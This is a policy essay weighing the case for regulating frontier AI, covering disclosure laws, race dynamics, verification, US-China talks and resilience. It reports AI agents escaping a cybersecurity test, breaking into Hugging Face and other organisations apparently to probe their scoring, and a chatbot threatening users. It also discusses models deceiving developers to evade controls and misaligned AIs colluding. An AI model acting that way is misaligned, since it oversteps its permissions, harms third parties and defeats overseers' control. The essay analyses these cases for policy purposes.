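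Casper and colleagues make a better argument about who holds the evidence. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers in their products, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. They add that technology companies pay for much AI research, and that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A government that waits for evidence under these conditions is relying partly on companies to disclose information that could be used against them.

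Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. The researchers accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they consider it a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because process rules produce the missing information.

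They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protections and documented shutdown procedures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had fully adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. California and New York have since passed laws that cover some of the others.

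Critics might object that 15 requirements are a burden, and that the information collected will later be used to justify harsher laws. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading companies have already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements. Harsher laws would follow only if the information persuaded legislators, and a democracy should not avoid learning things for fear of that. This is convincing for large companies, but the burden on small ones would depend on which models the law classed as frontier models.

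In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, say that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments pursue "highly committal policy". They want researchers to catalogue the risks and measure how much AI adds to each existing danger (the marginal risk). They also call for a catalogue of possible policies and a blueprint that matches them to different conditions.

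Casper and colleagues find these goals easy to agree with but too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. They also object that the article did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors. A general note about unlisted affiliations was added later. Readers were entitled to know about these ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Both would demand strong evidence for the most restrictive rules. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, and Casper and colleagues mainly object that Bommasani's group gives regulators no particular role in these measures. Li has since moved closer to compulsory measures. In 2025 she co-led a report for California's governor that recommended transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.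 It also drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels.

Neither programme settles what happens when the reports reveal a serious danger. A regulator that can only collect documents would have better information about the danger but no power to stop the company. Someone has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to justify a restrictive rule, and the two groups may still disagree widely about that.

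### What the incidents of 2026 showed

People who favour waiting expect AI's dangers to become visible before they become catastrophic, and in 2026 some of those dangers did become visible. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. By the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations, during tests dating back to April. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's case and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

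These incidents showed that agents given an ordinary task can do serious and illegal things that nobody asked for, and that leading companies could not reliably contain them. They did not show an AI system trying to take power or defeating a determined attempt to shut it down. The damage was also recoverable, which advocates of waiting would want from a warning.

State legislators, Altman and the 400 scientists who signed the October appeal took the incidents as a reason to act, but how many people changed their minds is less clear. Hinton and Bengio were worried long before July, and many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" so soon after OpenAI's disclosure probably held their views already. Nobody has repeated the AI Impacts survey since, and public concern about the pace of AI hardly changed.

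Trump and LeCun were unmoved. LeCun has a point when he blames engineering failures, since better isolation might have kept the agents inside their tests. But engineering failures are not a reason to leave the companies alone. Governments regulate aircraft and nuclear reactors largely to prevent such failures, and a company that cannot isolate today's agents gives little reason to trust it with more capable ones.

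The year's events also gave some support for waiting. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on what chatbots say, because few people had seen agents do much. Legislators now know to ask how companies isolate their tests and how quickly they report a break-in. Amodei's view that the 2023 call for a pause was premature therefore seems reasonable, even to someone who thinks rules are now needed.

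But waiting works only if the government also responds. In the worked example, q is the chance that a warning appears, the people in charge recognise it, and they act before it is too late. If these three steps were equally likely, each would need a chance of about 88% for q to reach 67%. In 2026, a warning appeared, but influential people disagreed about whether it was one. By early December, nearly five months after the break-in, Congress had not passed a law in response.

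An early warning about hacking also doesn't guarantee an early warning about loss of control. A system capable of escaping human control might behave well until it had the chance, and the last small incident before then might look much like earlier ones. People who recommend waiting can partly address this by saying in advance what would change their minds, as Ball did before OpenAI released o1. Otherwise, they can dismiss each new incident as too minor to justify a law, and a government can keep waiting after the evidence has arrived.

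## What does caution cost, and can it backfire?

The argument for caution assumes that governments can undo restraint but not a catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, for example, Tan (2026) calls the gains lost through delay "recoverable and finite". That is true for a company that releases a product a year late, but not for patients who die waiting for a cure, and perhaps not for a country that falls behind a rival.

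### Growth and lives against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his simpler model, a planner decides for everyone how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. At the start, people value being alive at six times their consumption.

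A 10% gain in consumption justifies a 1% chance of death only while people value being alive at less than ten times their consumption. The value they place on being alive, relative to their consumption, rises as they get richer, because extra money matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion.

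| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (each doubling of consumption is worth the same) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, none of these planners uses AI at all. The model doesn't settle whether growth justifies the danger, because two people who agree about the risk can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer.

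Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than higher incomes do. Suppose the planner values each year 2% less than the one before, half of that decline because 1% of people die each year. If AI halves the death rate, the decline falls to 1.5% a year and the whole future is worth a third more, which would justify a one-off 25% chance of losing it. Jones's fuller model, which includes births and deaths, gives a similar acceptable risk when AI halves mortality. But the calculation gives less weight to people born later. If they count equally, and the population would level off at the same size with or without AI, halving the death rate adds much less value, while extinction would still mean losing everyone.

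Even small technical choices can change such results. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best pause in some cases. The corrected version recommends a pause in some of them.

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that during the Covid pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of output. Spread over a decade, that is more than a tenth of output each year. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified for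 most of the values he considers, even if future generations count for nothing, and giving them weight raises the figure. If the money doesn't reduce the risk, the right amount is zero. His paper also concerns spending, and a government could fund a great deal of safety research without delaying AI or the medicines it might help develop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about extinction from AI, makes the best-known case that delay does serious harm. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superhuman AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will eventually die. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette that Stuart Russell and others use. If people have about 40 years left on average, and a successful superhuman AI would keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds,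 they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Building it would then raise average life expectancy unless the chance of immediate death exceeded about 97%.

This figure does not mean that developers should hurry at a 90% risk, since waiting could lower it. Bostrom also models delay, and under many assumptions he favours developing superhuman AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A simpler calculation shows what the best delay depends on. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superhuman AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, launching it today carries a 20% risk of extinction, and each year of safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk.

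| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if only people now alive count | Best delay if a year's wait loses 0.01% of the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About 300 years |
| 10% | 10 years | About 50 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 10 years |

The last column gives full weight to future generations, on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. The middle column shows that even his premises sometimes favour delay. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about those now living should still wait a decade.

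Patients usually decide for themselves whether to have surgery, but a single decision about superhuman AI would bind everyone. Some people would accept a 20% chance of death for a very long life, and others would refuse, perhaps because they have young children. Bostrom's calculation also attributes the medical gains to superhuman AI. If more limited systems could deliver half of them, as Max Tegmark's remarks about controllable tools suggest, waiting for superhuman AI would delay only about half of those gains.

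### A race that nobody wants to win

All these models assume that someone can decide for everyone, which *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls "a big if". If one country slows down and another does not, the danger may move to the other.

Tan studies a race between two players, such as the United States and China, in which the first to deploy AI that can do all human cognitive work takes nearly the whole prize. If the system does not share its makers' goals, both players suffer the same catastrophe. Suppose the prize is worth 10, building the system costs 1, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 for each side. Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13. Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each side therefore prefers to deploy first, even though it expects a net loss.

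Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter either player, because both suffer the same harm whoever causes it. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 100, going first would be worth −193 and going second −200, so going first would still be better by 7.

The race gets worse when players believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a player thinks its rival's system would have a 30% chance of causing the catastrophe, against 20% for its own, going first also lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the more it wants to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have all justified building powerful AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others.

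Tan mostly sets aside the possibility that both players hold back. Each would then get 0, which is better than −13, so a player who trusted the other to wait would have no reason to go first. Tan assumes that the rival is already racing, but acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that cooperation can last when the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two papers differ mainly over whether it is too late to establish trust, and less over the mathematics.

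Events in 2026 partly support each of them. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Altman and Amodei said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and that Altman said this had been a real competitive disadvantage. Companies that thought second place meant ruin would be unlikely to slow down. Second place has also been worth something so far. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. But a lead that small also means China could overtake the United States during a short American pause.

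Tan proposes two ways to change what the players stand to gain or lose. The first is a deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the catastrophe, or 200 in the example. Tan admits that nobody could pay a deposit that large if the catastrophe were global ruin, but a smaller one would still discourage some unsafe launches. The second is to guarantee the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 49% in the example. Monitoring would make the race less intense while both players were far from the finish, but a player that saw its rival about to win might launch an unsafe system in desperation. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with a shared prize. But each player would find it hard to believe its rival's promise to hand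 over half the gains after winning.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary of energy, doubts that monitoring AI would work. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, although companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. He argues that AI offers inspectors nothing comparable, because developers publish their methods, anyone can buy or rent chips, and a thief can copy a finished model in seconds. From outside, a computing cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) looks the same as one forecasting the weather.

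Koonin expects countries to break any agreement that becomes burdensome. He thinks democracies would comply openly, while an authoritarian state could cheat in secret. He calls rules that slow only the West "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution". He thinks even a democracy would struggle to keep its promise for long, because oncologists, farmers and software developers would be giving up something useful.

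People who think governments could verify that an agreement is being kept reply that frontier development takes far more than the "credit card and a cloud account" that Koonin mentions. Meta reported that training its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, released in 2024, took about 6.4 million hours of time on high-end chips. Renting that time at $2 an hour would cost about $13 million, and the company renting out the chips would know who the customer was. Frontier models need much more computing. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could count them as they leave the factory. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips should also save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records.

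American policy already treats chips as a bottleneck. In November, the Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The loophole shows that inspectors need to know who is using the chips as well as how many there are. They will also have to watch smaller facilities as developers learn to train capable models with less computing. Koonin's objection is therefore weak against a short agreement about the largest training runs but much stronger against a ban meant to last for decades.

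Koonin's colleagues at the Hoover Institution don't all share his pessimism. He notes that the historian Niall Ferguson wants a rapid US–China détente built on AI arms control. Koonin himself supports narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear ones. At home, he wants frontier companies to document their models' capabilities, test results and accidents for a government body that can require fixes before a problem becomes a public crisis.

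### What China has offered and refused

Senior Chinese experts have rejected a general slowdown. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount", the *South China Morning Post* reported the next day. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao said China should not hinder AI development because of one concern or another.

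Gao made an important exception for systems that could exceed the limits of their design or rewrite their own goals, and would accept restrictions on them, The Free Press Journal reports. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a system that builds its own successor could well fall under Gao's exception. At the same forum, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, but he also called for compulsory incident reports.

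Some Chinese reluctance reflects a belief that the danger is still far off. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Eric Xu of Huawei thinks Chinese labs cannot yet see the risks that American labs describe, and that they should build faster. *China also thinks AI could kill us* (Mint, 2026) reports similar views from engineers. Official statements nevertheless treat loss of control as a serious risk. China's internet regulator warned in 2025 that AI might one day compete with humanity for control. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* wrote in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. If Chinese opinion depends on what Chinese labs observe, it could change as their models improve, much as Amodei's did.

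Talks between the two governments have produced little that anyone could enforce. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. By early December, it was unclear whether the incident channel was working. Gong wants the two sides to agree on what counts as an AI accident, which they would need to do before exchanging useful reports.

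Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*) that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". American legislators therefore can't assume that China would join a pause. They have more reason to expect some cooperation on incident reports, because Chinese experts say they want it and neither side would lose its position in the race by cooperating.

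### Rules that protect the biggest companies

Regulation can also backfire by reducing competition. If an annual audit costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million spends 10%. Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, reduced competition among the companies that supply technology to websites. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that, in the week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology providers. Websites were more likely to drop small providers than large ones, and concentration in that market rose by 17%.

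A legislature can limit this problem by exempting small developers or paying for their audits. Exemptions are more dangerous in a licensing system, which is meant to stop unapproved companies from building dangerous models, because an exempt small company might build one. But refusing exemptions strengthens the companies that already have licences.

LeCun's fear of centralised control therefore counts most against licensing and restrictions on open models. Ball has a similar worry about a ban that exempts approved researchers. But leaving companies alone could also concentrate power. Training frontier models is already so expensive that only a few companies can do it, and if Tan is right about what the winner stands to gain, an unregulated race could give one company more power than any licensing office would have granted.

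### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on training does not stop other progress. Suppose that each year the computing power available to a developer doubles, and better methods double what developers can do with a given amount of it. After a two-year pause, the first new training run could be equivalent to one 16 times as large as the last run before the pause. Without the pause, developers and the public would have seen several intermediate models and learned from their failures.

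The pause has made the change more sudden, though the final model is no more capable than it would have been otherwise. The pause may also make the jump smaller, because investors have less reason to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use for frontier training. Governments could reduce the jump further by raising the permitted scale of training in steps, with time for testing between them. A pause with a fixed end date would instead encourage companies to stockpile chips and start the largest training run they could afford as soon as it ended.

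### Nuclear power as a warning

Opponents of early rules often point to nuclear power as a technology that fear made too expensive. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimate that Germany's decision to close its reactors led to more burning of fossil fuels and about 1,100 extra deaths a year. This precaution caused harm that reversing the policy could not undo.

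Safety standards can keep getting stricter. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable". Critics argue that companies can never know when they have done enough under such a standard, since any safety measure they can afford may come to seem reasonable. A law that required AI developers to reduce risk as far as possible, without stating an acceptable level, could have the same problem.

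Regulation explains only part of what happened to nuclear power, however. American reactor orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, several years before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, as electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected. In a 2020 study in *Joule* covering five decades of construction costs, Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors, such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules accounted for only part of the later growth in the cost of containment buildings. South Korea also regulated its reactors, but its construction costs fell over several decades while it repeatedly built similar designs.

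The worst cases are different too. Chernobyl was a terrible accident, but people recovered from it and could compare its toll with that of coal. The worst accident with superhuman AI might kill everyone. The nuclear analogy works much better for ordinary AI products, such as a diagnostic tool that a regulator keeps out of hospitals for years even though it would save more patients than it harmed.

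Some light rules seem to have helped the nuclear industry. After Three Mile Island, American operators set up an institute that inspects plants and circulates lessons from accidents. Over the following decades, American reactors went from producing under 60% of their potential output to about 90%. Other changes, including better management, contributed to this, but sharing accident reports clearly did not cripple the industry.

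### Which rules carry these costs?

| Possible cost | Incident reports and audits | Licensing | Pause or prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later cures and growth | Very small unless audits delay releases | Depends on how fast officials decide | Large, and grows each year |
| Losing ground to a rival country | Small | Moderate if approval is slow | Large unless the rival also stops |
| Entrenching large companies | Real, but exemptions can limit it | Large | Depends on who gets an exemption |
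| A sudden jump in capability afterwards | None | Small if approvals are gradual | Likely if the limit ends all at once |

These differences matter because critics often use the harm a pause would do to argue against rules in general. Bostrom's reasoning about lost lives is a strong argument against a ban lasting decades, but it could support an audit that delayed superhuman AI by a month. If superhuman AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a month's delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.07% of the people now alive, so the audit would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. A competent audit might well do that if the risk were 10%, but no audit could if the risk were 0.01%. Supporters would then have to justify the audit by the smaller accidents it prevented.

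## Which rules make sense whoever turns out to be right?

A rule can be worth having whether superhuman AI would be disastrous or harmless. It may prevent enough ordinary accidents to justify itself, or be so little burden that even a small risk of catastrophe justifies it. In 2025, two groups with opposite expectations worked out which rules they could both support. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superhuman within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Members of both groups looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a workshop that July and were surprised to find none.

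Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* describes what the two camps agree on. Both would require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and both want independent auditors to evaluate models during training as well as at the end. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both think that rapid self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous if nobody outside knew about it.

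The essay shows that people can support these measures without agreeing on the chance of extinction. But a handful of writers don't represent everyone who shares their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, accept far more regulation than Thierer or President Trump does.

### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so it covers disasters far smaller than extinction. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within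 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if the deception reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The July break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law. California could easily fix this by making any unauthorised break-in by a model reportable.

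New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires similar documents from similar companies. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more power. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which is $1.5 billion for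 a company with revenue of $50 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

Companies can show that they comply with the European law by following a code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cyberattack that involves their model. According to *Radical Optionality*, the code calls for much more detail than the American state laws, and some of that information goes to a regulator, whereas the state laws mostly require publication. Companies can give a regulator sensitive details that would help criminals or competitors if published. Publication lets outside researchers check a company's claims, which matters more where the government has few experts of its own.

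There is little evidence on compliance, partly because the leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the European code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, though it still has to comply with the Act. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework promised. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to word those frameworks vaguely.

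The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. The six companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The outside auditor goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law and could not be fined. The federal bills promised since the November elections, including Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, could make audits compulsory, but none had become law by early December.

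Whistleblower protections are also incomplete. SB 53 adds protection only for employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who came across a danger by chance might not qualify. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to the appropriate federal agency, even if the company has broken no law. That matters for a new technology because a company can release something dangerous before any law forbids it.

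Even a small risk of catastrophe could be enough to justify these rules. Suppose that reporting costs 20 companies $5 million a year each, or $1 billion over a decade, and removes a thousandth of the risk because somebody notices a danger sooner. If a catastrophe would cost 20 years of world output, as in the earlier examples, the break-even probability is about 0.05%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is well above that. Ball's 0.01% is below it, so someone who shared his estimate would also have to count the hacks and frauds that reporting helped prevent to justify the rule. Audits that cost ten times as much would have to remove 1% of the risk to break even at the same probability.

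### Building capacity first

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who wrote *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to prepare for it as fast as they can. They start from four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to govern them.
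3. Any technology with such large civilian and military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock use the third assumption to answer people who would leave AI to the market. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, so even a strong believer in free markets accepts some control over a technology with enough military power. Winter and Bullock suspect that people who want no regulation of AI doubt, without saying so, that it will become that powerful. If it does, governments will step in, and unprepared officials are likely to act late and badly.

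They also reject strict precaution. Restrictions in democracies might not reduce the risk if authoritarian states kept developing AI, and powerful AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. They add that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. They start from the view that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They admit this is a rough guide. It is especially rough for extinction, because no surviving society could have such a disaster in its past.

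Besides reporting and whistleblower protection, they recommend these measures:

- a legal basis and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body
- better pay for government experts, and a reserve of outside specialists to call on in an emergency
- security standards to stop spies from stealing frontier models
- permission for companies to share safety information without breaking antitrust law
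- legal definitions that an agency can update

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 illustrates the need for flexible definitions. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind DeepSeek-R1. R1 would also fall below California's present threshold by a factor of about 25, and below Europe's by about 2.5. The European Commission can change its threshold or designate a model individually, but California's legislature would have to amend the law. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are less accountable to voters than legislatures, and want elected officials to supervise the agencies closely.

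They also advise Congress not to override state laws before it has rules of its own. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so reversing a premature override could take years. If Congress adopts national disclosure rules, it can replace the states' versions in the same bill.

Winter and Bullock claim that all this would barely hinder innovation. Their best example is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. None of those companies objected to the basic idea, though some wanted changes. Preparing such an email takes testing and record-keeping, but frontier companies already do most of that. The claim is less convincing for audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are a heavier burden, and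 for security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, which could slow researchers down every day. Their proposed security standards are voluntary, so a company could avoid that slowdown by ignoring them, but this would leave its models exposed.

They are too relaxed about public money. They would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital", and say a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure a thousand times over, but whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 5% chance of removing 1% of the risk and otherwise does nothing. With the same loss as before, its break-even probability is about 0.9%, more than twice the superforecasters' median. A $100 million programme with the same chance of success would break even at about 0.009%, which is below even Ball's estimate. The American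 testing body gets about a tenth of the money that its British counterpart does, so it is probably nearer the second case.

### Would a prepared government act in time?

Preparing for the wrong disaster can leave a government nearly as helpless as not preparing. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the government's plans did not cover a virus that people could spread without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments plan around what they must be able to do in many different emergencies. Officials can ask, for example, who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge and who has the legal power to shut the computers down. They can do this without estimating how likely the event is.

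The team tried the method on four kinds of emergency: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. In most cases, they judged that a government could not use the necessary response in time unless it had prepared. Existing institutions coped better with biological and cyber emergencies than with the other two. In some loss-of-control scenarios, as many as 12 of the 13 rated responses were indispensable, so a single gap could make the effort fail. But the team rated only 13 of 65 possible responses, each at most twice, and calls the numbers illustrative.

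One of its tentative findings is that mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule, whether the aim was to avoid regret or to insure against the worst case. If a larger group of experts found the same, governments could start on those two before settling how much risk to accept. The ranking changed only when the team considered just the responses that could stop a crisis outright, in which case containing models already in use came first.

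Winter and Bullock's plan is weakest at containment. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. They think this danger is already visible in the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials appear to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. Their caution is reasonable, but it could leave a skilled agency without the authority to stop a disaster. A legislature could reduce both dangers by granting a narrow power in advance, such as the power to order a 14-day suspension that lapses unless a court extends it.

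### Limiting harm whatever its source

Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point to the history of computer security. After worms began to spread through the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and released fixes faster. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could download these tools freely, but defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems.

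They want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which have few security staff. To guard against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. All of this helps against human criminals even if AI never improves again. For example, a $10 billion screening programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic costing $10 trillion by 0.1 percentage points.

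The other half of their proposal is to reduce uncertainty. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the original essay, explains that they want public funding for research on how AI causes harm in use, and better monitoring of risks. It divides their resilience measures into four groups. Three of these protect democratic institutions, build the skills needed for defence, or are useful however AI develops. The fourth assumes that people remain in control of AI, so it would fail if they lost control, which is the outcome that worries Hinton and Bengio.

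The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes that objection at length. A good password stops ordinary thieves but not a determined national intelligence service. Intelligence agencies therefore also check whether their own staff are secretly working for the other side. The AI Futures Project thinks people will need to do the equivalent with superhuman AI, by making sure it isn't hostile. Using one AI to defend against another would not help if both had goals their makers did not intend, because the two might strike a deal.

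The two groups agree that outside controls can manage weaker systems, and the AI Futures Project values such controls because they provide more time. Resilience may also help somewhat against a superhuman system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that many scenarios of AI catastrophe rely on technologies such as engineered pathogens, so monitoring the equipment that makes them would deny a weapon to a rogue AI as well as to terrorists. Monitoring would not stop a system that worked by persuading people or by a method nobody had foreseen. People who fear superhuman AI therefore have good reason to support resilience without relying on it.

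The groups disagree more sharply about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in few hands, because freely available models are only months behind the best ones and a defence that depends on secrecy could collapse after one technical breakthrough. The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely makes a society better at responding to emergencies. It draws an analogy with financial sanctions, which a government can tighten more easily with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A legislature can pay for hospital security and DNA screening without resolving this dispute.

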